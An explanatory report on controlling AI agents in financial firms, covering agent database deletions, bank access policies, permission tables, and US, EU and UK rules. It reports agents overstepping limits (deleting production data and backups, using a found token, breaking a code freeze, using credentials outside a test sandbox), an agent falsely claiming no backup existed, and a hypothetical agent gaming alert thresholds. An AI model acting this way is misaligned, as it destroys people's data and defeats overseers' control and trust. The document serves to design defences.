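Kaya and colleagues also ran a set of scripted mistakes, with no model involved. In one, a clean-up meant for staging, a rehearsal copy of production, ran against production instead. Neither the restricted login nor a filter for dangerous commands stopped it, because the command was an ordinary deletion aimed at the wrong data. Only a login that cannot change production would have prevented it. An agent that investigates trade breaks can work with such a login, because separate software posts the corrections.

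### What Replit changed

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" on 20 July and said the company had started to separate development and production databases. According to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, new apps in the first version began with a clean production database, and developers moved changes into it themselves. Replit also gave the agent access to its documentation, made it easier to restore from backups, and announced a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. Lemkin welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

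Replit has since separated development from production more strictly. According to its current documentation, *Development and production databases*, the agent reads live data through a read replica, a continuously updated copy that accepts no changes. The agent cannot modify the production database directly.

The agent can still affect production indirectly. It can change the structure of the development database, and Replit applies those changes to production when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a temporary copy and waits for approval. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm the rename when asked, publishing deletes the data in that column. The risk of losing production data this way therefore depends on how carefully the user reads the prompts before approving the changes.

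### Amazon's two accounts and two lost sets of backups

A 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025 raised the question of whether to blame an AI agent or its permissions. Four people familiar with the matter, cited in the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers had not required the usual approval from a second person.

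Amazon disputes this account. It attributes the interruption to a misconfigured access role, which it calls "user error", and says the same could have happened with any tool or by hand. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

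Employees also told the newspaper that another Amazon AI tool had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon first replied that this second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

The two accounts of the December event differ less than they seem to. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, which concedes that they were involved, and both accounts describe permissions that were too broad. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for production access. An engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but might have chosen a less drastic repair. The deletion happened because the agent chose it and the role permitted it.

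Two incidents in 2026, both summarised by Kaya and colleagues, show why backups should be kept where an agent cannot delete them. In February an agent moving the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club relied on an outdated record of what was running and destroyed the production database together with its automatic snapshots. The data was restored a day later from a snapshot that AWS support held internally. In April an agent at PocketOS ran into a credential problem while working on staging. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that contained the production database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, according to an account cited in *SNARE* (2026), a paper on overeager coding agents. The hosting provider recovered the data from its own copies and then changed its interface to delay deletions.

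In both cases, the credential that could delete the data could also delete the customer's backups. Restricting the database login would not have helped, because the agents acted on the infrastructure underneath the database. A firm needs at least one backup under an account its agents cannot reach. In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show's coming season, and the makers apparently had no working copy, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*.

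### How often agents do this

Nobody knows how frequent such incidents are. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 publicly disclosed events from 2022 to 2026. In 92 of them, an AI system failed without any attacker, and 87 of those caused real harm. The researchers warn that the registry gives no failure rate, because it doesn't include the runs in which nothing went wrong.

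Severity figures have a similar problem. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) analysed 547 incidents with coding agents and found data loss in 31.1% of them. People are more likely to report an agent that destroys their data than one that makes a harmless mistake, so data loss probably accounts for a smaller share of all failures.

Harmless cases often go unrecorded. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team in which two agents dropped tables in production. Both tables were temporary and the developers intended to rebuild them, so the organisation did not treat the deletions as security incidents. Yet the agents could have dropped important tables just as easily. According to The Decoder, Amazon told reporters that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but a comparison would require counts for work done with and without them. A firm can measure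 its own rate of destructive commands by logging every one an agent attempts in production, including harmless and refused ones, and dividing the total by the number of runs.

### A position database at midday

There seems to be no published case of an agent deleting a trading firm's position records, so the likely consequences have to be inferred. Suppose a proprietary firm has sold options that lose $40,000 for every $1 rise in a $50 stock, and owns 40,000 shares to offset this. At noon an agent empties the table that records the firm's shares.

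An empty table is more dangerous than a missing one, because the hedging program's next query succeeds and returns zero. The program then treats the firm as unhedged and buys another 40,000 shares for $2 million. If the agent had dropped the whole table instead of emptying it, the query would have failed, and a well-written program would have stopped. Trading programs should therefore also treat a sudden fall to zero as a fault and stop.

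Other work would have to stop too. Software could no longer check new orders against position limits, and the risk report would be wrong. In the United States, a broker must mark each sale as long or short, which depends on what the seller owns. Orders already at an exchange would keep trading because the exchange doesn't use the firm's database, so staff should cancel them first. Settlement of earlier trades would continue from the clearing house's records.

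The firm can rebuild its total position from executions. Suppose it held 30,000 shares at last night's close, then bought 25,000 and sold 15,000 this morning. Its position is now 30,000 + 25,000 − 15,000 = 40,000 shares. The executions are in the firm's FIX logs and in the records of its brokers and exchanges. A program must count each one once and leave out any that the exchange cancelled.

The replay must also start from the time of the backup. If the firm restores a backup from 10:00, when it had already bought 10,000 of the 25,000 shares, the restored position is 40,000 shares. Replaying the whole morning's trades then counts those 10,000 shares twice and gives 50,000.

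| Record | Where to find it | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Total position | Last close plus executions | Deliveries and stock splits recorded only in the database |
| Position of each desk | Desk names on the original orders | Transfers between desks |
| Trades agreed by phone | The other party's records | Details that neither side has written down |
| Corrections to bookings | Approval system, if separate | The corrections and the reasons for them |
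| Open orders | Status requests to exchanges | The purpose of each order |

Transfers between desks are easy to miss because no exchange records them. If desk A gave desk B 5,000 shares at 11:00, the firm's rebuilt total is still correct and matches the prime broker's figure, but each desk's position is wrong by 5,000 shares.

A database backup combined with an archived log of changes can restore the database to 11:59, which recovers most of these records. The firm then adds only the executions since that minute. In Kaya and colleagues' scripted tests, each vendor's minimum documented backup set-up undid every loss of protected records on four databases. Those tests were easy, with little data and no legitimate changes between the backup and the mistake. PostgreSQL doesn't archive its log by default, so a firm has to turn archiving on before a loss happens.

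Restoring a backup cannot reverse the purchase of the extra 40,000 shares. If the stock falls by $1 before the firm notices and sells them, the firm loses $40,000. A restore also cannot recover a trader's reason for a manual correction if nobody recorded it before the last saved change. The log of the agent's commands should be in another system. Otherwise, deleting the database may also destroy the evidence of how the deletion happened.

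Lemkin could wait for his data because a list of executives changes little in a day. A trading firm would have minutes to decide whether to wait for a restore, rebuild its records from executions or reduce its risk. If it believed an agent's false statement that no backup existed, it might choose a slow manual rebuild or sell positions without accurate records of them. Staff therefore need to have rehearsed a recovery procedure without the agent and to know how long a full restore takes.

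## Who may run agents and change settings: Goldman Sachs, BNY and Two Sigma

The agents that deleted databases at Replit and PocketOS had permissions their tasks did not need. A coding agent usually gets its permissions from the employee who starts it, so a firm that wants to limit what its agents can do must also decide which employees may run them.

Goldman Sachs updated its internal guidance in October 2026 to limit Anthropic's Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub coding tools largely to engineers. Bloomberg saw the guidance and reported it on 2 November. According to State of AI's *Goldman Sachs Is Pulling Claude Code From Its Bankers and Traders* (2026), "strats", who work across trading, quantitative research and software engineering, also keep their access.

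### What Goldman's traders lost

For months, traders and bankers had used the tools to monitor clients' trading flows, model market moves and positions, and produce text and charts. As recently as July, Marco Argenti praised this "vibe coding", in which someone describes a program and an AI model writes it. Employees without technical training built first versions of programs and passed them to the bank's engineers to improve.

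Goldman spokesman Nick Carcaterra said the bank tries out AI tools in different departments and considers productivity and risk management before deciding who should use them in the long term, according to *高盛收紧Claude Code等AI编程工具权限，部分交易员不满* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. *Who in your business should have an AI coding agent?* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Goldman has not linked its restrictions on the tools to any particular incident.

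Goldman has withdrawn the outside agents that can write and run code by themselves, but its own AI assistant is still available to everyone. Some traders were unhappy. Cornelißen (2026), in *Goldman Sachs*, calls the justification thin and argues that the problem lies more in rules and training. Cornelißen adds that the affected teams currently have no in-house substitute, so their work has slowed again.

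Training would deal with some of the danger. Heaton mentions 1,122 public Claude Code files that leaked passwords, and warns that people who have never used a developer's tools are the most likely to publish a file they didn't know existed. A short course could cover that risk, but it wouldn't provide the review, testing and controlled release that an engineer's code normally goes through.

Suppose a trader writes a script that adds up customers' trades every morning. One day a customer sells ¥150 million of shares, worth about $1 million, and the script counts the sale as $150 million. The trader would probably notice the error, but three colleagues who had started hedging from the script's output might not. They would be relying on it as a production system even though it has no tests or owner.

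Harrison (2026), in *Goldman’s shift on AI highlights the gap between prototype and production*, expects more institutions to take AI tools away from traders and bankers, and thinks they have good reasons. Under the arrangement Argenti described in July, engineers took over the prototypes, which was one way to address the gap between prototype and production. Goldman has roughly 47,000 staff, including a little over 12,000 developers, so most of the people who know what a desk needs can no longer build even a first version with these tools. A less drastic rule would let them build on copies of the data and forbid anyone else to rely on the result until an engineer has taken it over. Goldman's stated reason is too general to show whether the bank considered such a rule.

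Goldman had separately removed Claude for its Hong Kong bankers in April after taking a strict view of its contract with Anthropic, according to The Standard's *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from using Anthropic AI source says*. The October guidance depends on a person's job, and Goldman's engineers still run the Claude-based trade accounting agents.

### Where other banks drew the line

PYMNTS compares Goldman with three other banks. MUFG, a Japanese banking group, built its own alternative to Claude Code. BNY, a US bank that holds securities for other institutions, runs more than 400 AI tools on Eliza, a governed in-house platform where staff across the bank can build such tools. Deutsche Bank gives coding assistants to more than 15,000 developers and holds the developers responsible for the code they add to the bank's shared repository.

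Like Goldman, Deutsche Bank gives coding agents mainly to developers. Developers who must answer for the code have a reason to read it, but a tired developer can still approve a bad change. BNY relies more on its platform. If staff can build applications only where the bank controls which data and functions those applications can reach, it matters less whether the builder is an engineer. Those controls don't cover output that someone copies into a spreadsheet and trades on.

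Banks also have to decide what their customers' agents may do. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, warned of "rogue agents" in October and said the bank does not allow outside agents, according to 商傳媒's *高盛收緊AI工具使用規範 金融業 AI 運用趨謹慎* (2026). The article also reports that Citigroup bars third-party agents from logging in to accounts or trading, and that Bank of America is restricting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments the agents authorise.

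Morgan Stanley is more open with data from its employee stock-plan systems. Almazora reports that corporate clients' agents will be able to fetch this data through the Model Context Protocol, and that the bank plans to offer this access to all 3,400 stock-plan clients by next year. The banks' policies differ partly because they cover different actions, and fetching data is less dangerous than making a payment.

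### BNY's digital employees

BNY calls some of its agents digital employees, assigns them to specific tasks and gives them nicknames. Robin Vince, the chief executive, has described one called Payment Pete, which has its own login, can operate in the bank's systems and has tasks every day. A human manager trains it and controls the quality of its work, which Vince compared to a performance review.

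Vince's description doesn't cover approvals, such as which payments the agent may alter on its own and which a person must release. Richard James, head of AI product at UBS, told Reuters that the bank's agents can execute trades and money transfers once a financial adviser has approved the transaction, as Almazora reports.

A manager's review cannot replace such an approval, because it happens afterwards and usually covers only a sample. Suppose a digital employee handles 500 payment instructions a day and gets 1% of them wrong, while its manager checks 20 at random. The manager will see an error on fewer than one day in five. After five days, there is still about a one-in-three chance that the manager has seen none of the 25 errors. Sampling will eventually expose a repeated fault, but a payment that the bank cannot afford to lose needs approval in advance.

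### The user's login or the agent's own

Claude Code typically runs with the same access as the person using it, whereas a BNY digital employee has its own login. The difference shows up in the audit trail. Suppose a trader named Chen asks an agent to raise the desk's order limit, and a colleague named Patel approves the change. With invented names and fields, the two arrangements might produce these records:

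```
14:02:07 user=chen set max_order_usd=2500000

14:02:07 user=agent-config-03 requested_by=chen
         approved_by=patel set max_order_usd=2500000
```

The first record comes from an agent that used Chen's login. Chen is clearly responsible, but an investigator can't tell whether Chen or the agent typed the number, so Chen can blame the agent if the number is wrong. The second record identifies everyone involved.

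An agent using Chen's login can also do everything else Chen is allowed to do. Chen might have access to customers' orders, the desk's positions and years of email, while the task requires access to only one setting. Most employees leave the rest alone because they know it isn't their business and could get them fired, but an agent may use whatever seems to help. Amazon's AI tools worked this way before the December 2025 interruption, according to the company's employees.

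Running the agent under Chen's login has advantages. Existing restrictions apply automatically, including row-level filters like the one in Jefferies' trade assistant, and the agent loses its access when Chen leaves the firm.

An agent with its own login can have far fewer permissions than any employee. The firm can also count the agent's mistakes separately and switch it off without locking anyone out. But the firm can't discipline an agent, so each one needs a named owner. At BNY, the managers of digital employees fill this role. If the owner leaves, the agent should stop until someone else takes over.

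An agent with its own login may also have more access than the person who asks it a question. Suppose a risk agent can read all four desks' positions, and Chen may see only one. By asking the agent for the firm's total, Chen learns roughly what the other three hold. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with few permissions uses a program with many. The remedy is to attach both identities to each request and allow only what both the agent and the user may do:

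| Action | Chen | Risk agent | Chen using the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read Chen's desk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the other three desks | No | Yes | No |
| Place an order for Chen's desk | Yes | No | No |

This gives the firm the accountability of a separate login and keeps Chen's existing restrictions. It doesn't help with an agent that runs overnight without a user's request, such as one that investigates surveillance alerts. Only the agent's own permissions limit what it can do, and the firm also has to restrict who can read the results.

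### Two Sigma's open parameters

Firms had trouble limiting access long before they had agents. In January 2025 the SEC (2025) announced settled charges against Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund manager, in a case that involved no LLM agent. The SEC charged the firm with failing to reasonably address known vulnerabilities in its investment models, and also found compliance and supervisory failures. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties, which also covered a separate breach of the SEC's whistleblower rule.

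At Two Sigma, a model's author and other employees could change the parameters the model read while it was in live use. Staff had recognised the weakness by March 2019, but the firm did not address it until August 2023.

In September 2025 the SEC charged a former employee, Jian Wu, with exploiting it. Between November 2021 and August 2023, Wu secretly altered at least fourteen models he had built or helped build, according to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025). He allegedly told the firm that the models made unique forecasts, when his changes made them copy those of other Two Sigma models. Prosecutors also brought criminal charges and put his gain at $23.5 million, Stempel reported for Reuters. They described Wu as a fugitive at the time, so no court had tested the allegations.

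A copied forecast can harm clients even if the original is good. As a simplified example, suppose ten models each pick a different stock, and a fund puts $10 million into each pick. If one model starts copying another, the fund puts nothing into the stock the altered model would have chosen and $20 million into the other model's pick. If that pick then falls 10%, the fund loses $2 million instead of $1 million. The SEC alleges that Two Sigma similarly traded in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that differed from its intended strategies.

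The case shows why a firm needs two principles of access control. The first, **least privilege**, gives a user or program only the access its task needs. A researcher needs to read the live parameters and experiment on a copy, but rarely needs to change the live ones. The rule would have blocked everyone who had no reason to change a given model, but it might not have blocked Wu, because a firm could reasonably decide that a model's author needs to adjust it.

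**Separation of duties** means that no one person can complete a sensitive change alone. Wu could have proposed new parameters, but someone else would have had to approve them. For this to work, the approver needs to see what the change does as well as the number that changes. A setting that goes from 0.3 to 0.9 looks harmless unless the approver also sees a comparison showing that the model's forecasts now closely match another model's.

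Each principle depends on the other. If researchers can still write directly to the live parameters, they can skip the approval. A firm should also run a nightly program that compares the live values with the last approved ones. Such a program could report an unapproved change within a day, whereas the alleged changes went on for about 21 months, according to the SEC's dates.

An agent running on a researcher's login would have had the researcher's write access. If someone asked it to improve a model's score on a measure of uniqueness, it might change whatever parameter affected the score, even with no bonus at stake, while giving little weight to the effect on the fund's trades.

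Agents can also undermine separation of duties. If Chen's agent drafts a change and Chen approves it, the log contains two names but only one person has considered the change. If Patel lets an agent handle approvals too, a change may go through without anyone considering it. When checking that two people took part, the firm should count an agent and the person it works for as one person. It should also require approvers to use something an agent cannot operate, such as a physical security key.

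### Permissions for four agents

The table gives a cautious starting point for four of the agents discussed so far. Its third and fourth columns correspond to the propose and act levels.

| Agent | May read | May propose | May change by itself | Who approves proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk reporting | Positions, prices and risk results for the desks its user may see | Commentary, new queries, explanations of unexplained profit | Its own drafts | Risk manager |
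| Orders | Client messages, orders, executions and the limits that apply | New orders, changes and cancellations | Its own unsent drafts | Trader |
| Surveillance | Orders, trades, market prices and staff messages | Closing or escalating an alert | Evidence in a case file, the order of the queue | Compliance analyst |
| Configuration | Settings, code, logs and installed versions | Edits to settings, rollbacks | Test environments; release of an approved version to one server | Engineer who did not request the change |

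The orders agent is not even allowed to cancel an order by itself, because cancelling a hedge leaves the firm exposed. A firm that has tested the agent thoroughly could let it cancel particular orders, such as those it can match to a client's written request.

The surveillance agent needs the broadest read access. Bloomberg Law reports that Deutsche Bank is working with Google Cloud on a model that looks for anomalies in orders, trades and market moves. An investigation usually needs the trader's messages too. The agent should therefore send its findings only to compliance staff. It should be able to read the thresholds that trigger alerts but not change them, since an agent that could raise a threshold could reduce its queue of alerts without investigating any.

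Giving one agent the permissions in two rows can be more dangerous than giving it either set alone. An agent with permission to change limits and place orders could raise a limit that blocked its order, then send the order again. An orders agent that can read the surveillance rules might help a trader stay just below their thresholds. For example, if a rule flags cancelled orders that are ten times the usual size, the trader could cancel orders nine times the usual size without being flagged.

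Separate logins don't control who can change settings if one agent can get another to make the change. When the orders agent asks the configuration agent for a higher limit, the request should name the trader behind it and go through the same approval as any other.

### Enforcing the table outside the model

Putting the table in each agent's instructions would not enforce it. At Replit, the agent broke a code freeze despite Lemkin's eleven warnings. An agent that is blocked may also use any credential it can find, as the one at PocketOS did. In tests Anthropic reported in November 2026, its recent models used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment) in about 3% of scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

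An agent is safer if it never holds a credential that could do harm. The model sends its tool call to a gateway, which identifies the agent and the user and checks the request against the table. If both are allowed to take the action, the gateway connects to the database or order system with a credential that the model never sees, then returns the result and records the call. The gateway also holds any change that needs approval until it is approved. The systems behind the gateway must refuse direct connections from the agent, or the agent can bypass the gateway.

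This works well for agents with few tools, but it is much harder for a coding agent like Claude Code, whose main tool is running programs. A program on a trader's computer can open any file the trader can open and connect to any system the trader is logged in to, so the table for that agent would list everything the trader may do. That may be the best argument for Goldman's restriction, although Goldman has not made it publicly. The argument also applies to engineers, many of whom have more dangerous permissions than a trader. Either group can use a coding agent more safely on a separate machine with copies of the data and no production credentials.

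An engineer can test the restrictions without a model by logging in as each agent in a test environment and running a script that attempts every action the table forbids, such as placing an order as the risk agent or closing an alert as the surveillance agent. Every attempt should fail. The firm should rerun the script whenever it adds a tool or changes a permission, but needn't when the supplier replaces the model, because the software that blocks the forbidden actions stays the same.

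## What supervisors require: FINRA's reports and the US bank model guidance

No US rule sets out which permissions a broker may give an agent, so each firm has to write its own version of the table above. The firm must still supervise the agent and keep records of the work, under rules that long predate language models.

FINRA's *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024), a notice to members, explains that FINRA intends its rules to be technologically neutral, so they apply to a firm's use of a language model as they do to any other tool. The most important rule for operations is Rule 3110, which requires a reasonably designed supervisory system that fits the firm's business. The rule doesn't mention agents, but if an agent corrects a broker's books, the broker's written procedures have to cover those corrections and someone has to be responsible for supervising them.

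The notice also covers technology from other companies, including AI features inside products a firm already uses. If a reconciliation vendor adds an agent in a software update, its customers have to supervise that agent. If the vendor's model makes a costly mistake, the broker may be able to recover money under its contract, but it still has to answer to FINRA, which can fine the firm or bar individuals from the industry but cannot penalize the agent.

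### Rules and suggestions

FINRA first discussed agents in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), as the law firm Debevoise noted in *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The risks FINRA lists include agents that act without approval or beyond their authority, steps that are hard to trace, leaks of sensitive data, a lack of specialist knowledge and badly designed rewards. For example, a surveillance agent trained to close alerts quickly might learn to close alerts about real misconduct.

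Ruppert repeated the list in January 2026 and described six types of agent that members had begun to explore. Most do support work, such as answering questions, writing software or investigating fraud, but one executes trades. His post included a disclaimer that it created no new requirements.

FINRA's next annual report, published on 7 December 2026, gives more detail on safeguards. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), FINRA suggests giving an agent as little access as possible and keeping it out of any system that trades, makes payments or changes accounts. It also suggests logging the agent's activity in detail and making clear who can shut it down.

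| Requirement or practice | Where it comes from | Status for a broker |
|---|---|---|
| A reasonably designed supervisory system | FINRA Rule 3110 | Rule |
| Automatic checks on orders before they reach a market | SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Rule |
| Order tickets, ledgers and business communications kept for set periods | SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 | Rule |
| Logs of prompts, outputs and model versions | FINRA's 2026 report | Suggestion |
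| Least privilege for human and non-human accounts | FINRA's 2026 report | Suggestion |
| No agent access to trading, payment or account-modification systems | FINRA's 2027 report | Suggestion |
| Clear authority to shut an agent down | FINRA's 2027 report | Suggestion |

A FINRA suggestion can still matter after something goes wrong. Suppose an agent reads a forged email and changes the bank details on 40 customers' accounts. FINRA can't charge the broker with ignoring a suggestion, but it can charge the broker under Rule 3110 if the broker's supervision was unreasonable. The broker would then have to explain why it gave the agent a kind of access that FINRA had publicly advised against. It might have a good answer, for instance that a person normally approved every change.

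Taken literally, the suggestion about access is stricter than some firms' current practice. UBS's agents can execute trades once an adviser approves, so they need some way to reach a trading system. Even an agent that only drafts orders could go against the suggestion if it saves them in the order management system with a login that can also send them. A firm can avoid this by having the agent save drafts in a separate store, from which ordinary software copies them into the order system under the trader's own login once the trader approves.

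Authority to shut down a faulty system would have helped at Knight Capital, where engineers had no clear guidance on when to disconnect one. A firm that uses agents has to name people who can stop each one, including at night, and decide what happens to unfinished work. If someone stops an agent after it has cancelled a client's order but before a trader has approved the replacement, the client has no order in the market, so whoever stops the agent needs a list of the agent's open tasks.

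### What the adoption figure counts

Almazora reports that a quarter of FINRA's member firms have told the regulator they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. This figure covers any use, so a firm that only summarises documents counts the same as one whose agents investigate trade breaks. Summarising and extracting information was the most common use in FINRA's report a year earlier.

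The figure also counts firms, not staff or trades. If only 25 of 100 firms use generative AI, but those 25 employ 90% of the workforce, the adoption rate is 25% by firm and could be as high as 90% by employee. FINRA's figure also depends on what firms report, so some of the increase may come from firms that had used the tools earlier without telling FINRA. The survey mentioned earlier, in which nearly half of firms had generative AI in production, doesn't contradict this figure, because the two cover different groups of firms.

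### The bank guidance that leaves agents out

Banks face further expectations for their models. From 2011 these came from SR 11-7, a letter that the Federal Reserve and the OCC developed together. In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. It describes good practice as keeping an inventory of models, validating each one (generally before first use) and comparing its output with actual outcomes. Good practice also includes what the agencies call "effective challenge", in which experts who are independent enough to be objective criticise the model and have the standing to get it changed.

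A footnote then excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Here is how the guidance seems to apply to some of the tools in earlier sections:

| Tool | Covered by SR 26-2? |
|---|---|
| Engine that calculates value at risk | Yes |
| Logistic regression that scores orders for signs of abuse | Yes |
| Script that matches two sets of trade records | No, because it follows fixed rules |
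| Agent that investigates the breaks | No, because it is agentic |

The guidance's scope is less clear when an agent uses a model that the guidance covers. The VaR engine in the earlier example calculated each desk's figure correctly, but the agent could still add the two figures and report a meaningless total. SR 26-2 warns that even a sound model carries high risk if someone misapplies it. A bank could therefore reasonably treat the agent's use of VaR figures as part of managing the VaR model, although the agent itself is out of scope.

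The exclusion doesn't free banks from managing the risks of agents. Under the same footnote, they should rely on their existing risk management and governance to choose controls for anything the guidance leaves out. SR 26-2 is not enforceable even for the models it covers, and banks will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. But the agencies can act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor model risk management.

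The guidance is addressed to banking organisations and is most relevant to those with more than $30 billion in assets. Neither SR 26-2 nor SR 11-7 has covered independent proprietary firms or brokers with no bank in their group. Those firms answer to market regulators, such as the SEC and FINRA. A broker in a banking group differs because the Federal Reserve supervises the whole group.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies planned to request information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including agents. As of early December 2026, they had apparently not done so.

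### The OCC's framework for examiners

In November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap for the banks it supervises by announcing, in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI. The US government now calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order, and the term doesn't imply that a bank's systems are smarter than people.

The framework, OCC (2026), is aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. Its sixteen components include permitted use, human control, testing, suppliers, and documentation and auditability. Its main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow. For example, the OCC says that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. The three levels of authority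 used earlier (read, propose and act) follow the same reasoning.

The OCC's framework does not set supervisory expectations for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A bank can still use it to predict what an examiner will ask. For a payments agent, the examiner might ask which payments the agent may start, who can stop it and how the bank tested it. The OCC expects to update the framework regularly.

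### Whether the gap matters

The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that SR 26-2 leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about agents for themselves. It cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies leave significant gaps. The growth rate is a poor guide to a bank's chance of facing such a lawsuit, because there can have been few of them in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have asked Congress to take the opposite approach to that of the banking agencies.

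By contrast, Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, writes that regulators say the technology changes too quickly for definitive guidance, but that banks must face the risks anyway.

The regulators' reason has some merit. Evidence on reviewers' fatigue suggests that requiring a person to review every agent action, which would have seemed prudent in early 2026, could let more errors through than having reviewers check fewer cases.

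Examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, without waiting for guidance, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that in September the umbrella group for state banking agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for state examiners. By October regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

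So banks face scrutiny but have trouble predicting it. Two examiners could look at similar reconciliation agents and disagree about whether 300 test cases were enough. A common standard for testing agents would help more than another list of risks. Even so, SR 26-2 doesn't set a number of test cases for ordinary models either, because the right amount of testing depends on what the model does.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

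The European Union legally requires some of what US supervisors only suggest. RTS 6, a set of technical standards for algorithmic trading, applies to investment firms that use computers to set order details such as timing, price or quantity with little or no human intervention. These firms must limit the price, value and volume of orders, test algorithms outside production and be able to cancel all open orders at once. A designated person must authorise each new algorithm, and the firm must assess its own compliance every year.

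Real-time alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. That requirement would not have helped Citigroup, where staff received prompt alerts but didn't escalate them.

An agent that chooses the price and timing of orders would fall under RTS 6, but one that drafts an order for a trader to check probably would not. A reconciliation agent is outside RTS 6 because the definition of algorithmic trading excludes the processing of trades after execution. It is still covered by the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, investment firms and trading venues since January 2025.

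DORA covers a firm's technology in general and doesn't single out agents. Firms must record, test, approve and verify changes to their systems, keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, and report major incidents. The first report is due within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. A firm that restores a backup on its own systems must use systems separate from the ones that failed. All of these duties would apply to an EU firm that lost a database the way Lemkin did.

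The United Kingdom kept RTS 6 when it left the EU. In September 2025 the FCA said it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, under which it had fined Citigroup. The PRA's principles for model risk, in force since May 2024 for banks that use internal models to calculate their capital, are broader than SR 26-2. They count a method as a model even if its output is qualitative, which can include text from a language model. Britain also makes individual senior managers accountable for specific areas of a firm, so a regulator can ask a named executive why an agent in that area had the access it did. The Bank of England has been considering kill switches, which would go further.

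### A record of one agent action

Whichever rules apply, a firm that has to explain an agent's mistake needs a record of what happened. SEC rules require brokers to keep order tickets and business communications for three years and ledgers for six. These rules predate agents and don't list prompts or tool calls. An agent's message to a customer is a business communication, but it is less clear whether the rules cover a search the agent ran before writing it. FINRA's report suggests keeping logs of prompts and outputs for accountability and troubleshooting, so it is safer to keep the search as well.

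Take the commission break from the earlier section, where an agent proposes cutting a commission from $200 to $100 because of an email that offers a discount. With invented names and numbers, a complete record would contain these fields:

| Field | Example | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Run, step and time | Run 8812, step 14, 18:42:07 | The order of events |
| Agent and user | recon-02, working for Diaz | Whose permissions applied |
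| Model version and settings | The supplier's exact version name; temperature 0 | Whether an update changed the agent's behaviour |
| Instructions | Version 31, with the full text | Whether the firm told the agent to do this |
| Data read | The ledger row, the custodian's record and the email, as they stood at the time | Whether the agent had the right facts |
| Tool calls and replies | Every request, including failed and refused ones | What the agent tried |
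| Proposal | Reduce the commission to $100 | What the agent wanted to change |
| Approver | Patel, 18:51:30, with a copy of the screen | Who decided, and on what evidence |
| Result | Ledger entry 55120; break closed | Whether the change matched the approval |

Suppose the head of the sales desk refused the discount in a later email, and the customer's next invoice exposes the mistake. If the log shows that the agent's search returned the refusal, the model misread or ignored it, and the firm should test whether the model does so in other cases. If the search covered only one mailbox, the firm needs to fix the tool. If the agent mentioned the refusal but Patel's screen cut it off, the fault is in the approval gate. All three failures produce the same wrong ledger entry, so the firm can't tell from the entry alone which one occurred.

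The firm can't recover a missing log by running the agent again, because the supplier may have retired the model, and even the same version may take a different path. In *DFAH-Bench*, only about half of the runs followed the most common path for their case. The log also has to include the exact version name, because a supplier can switch a general name to a new model without the firm changing anything.

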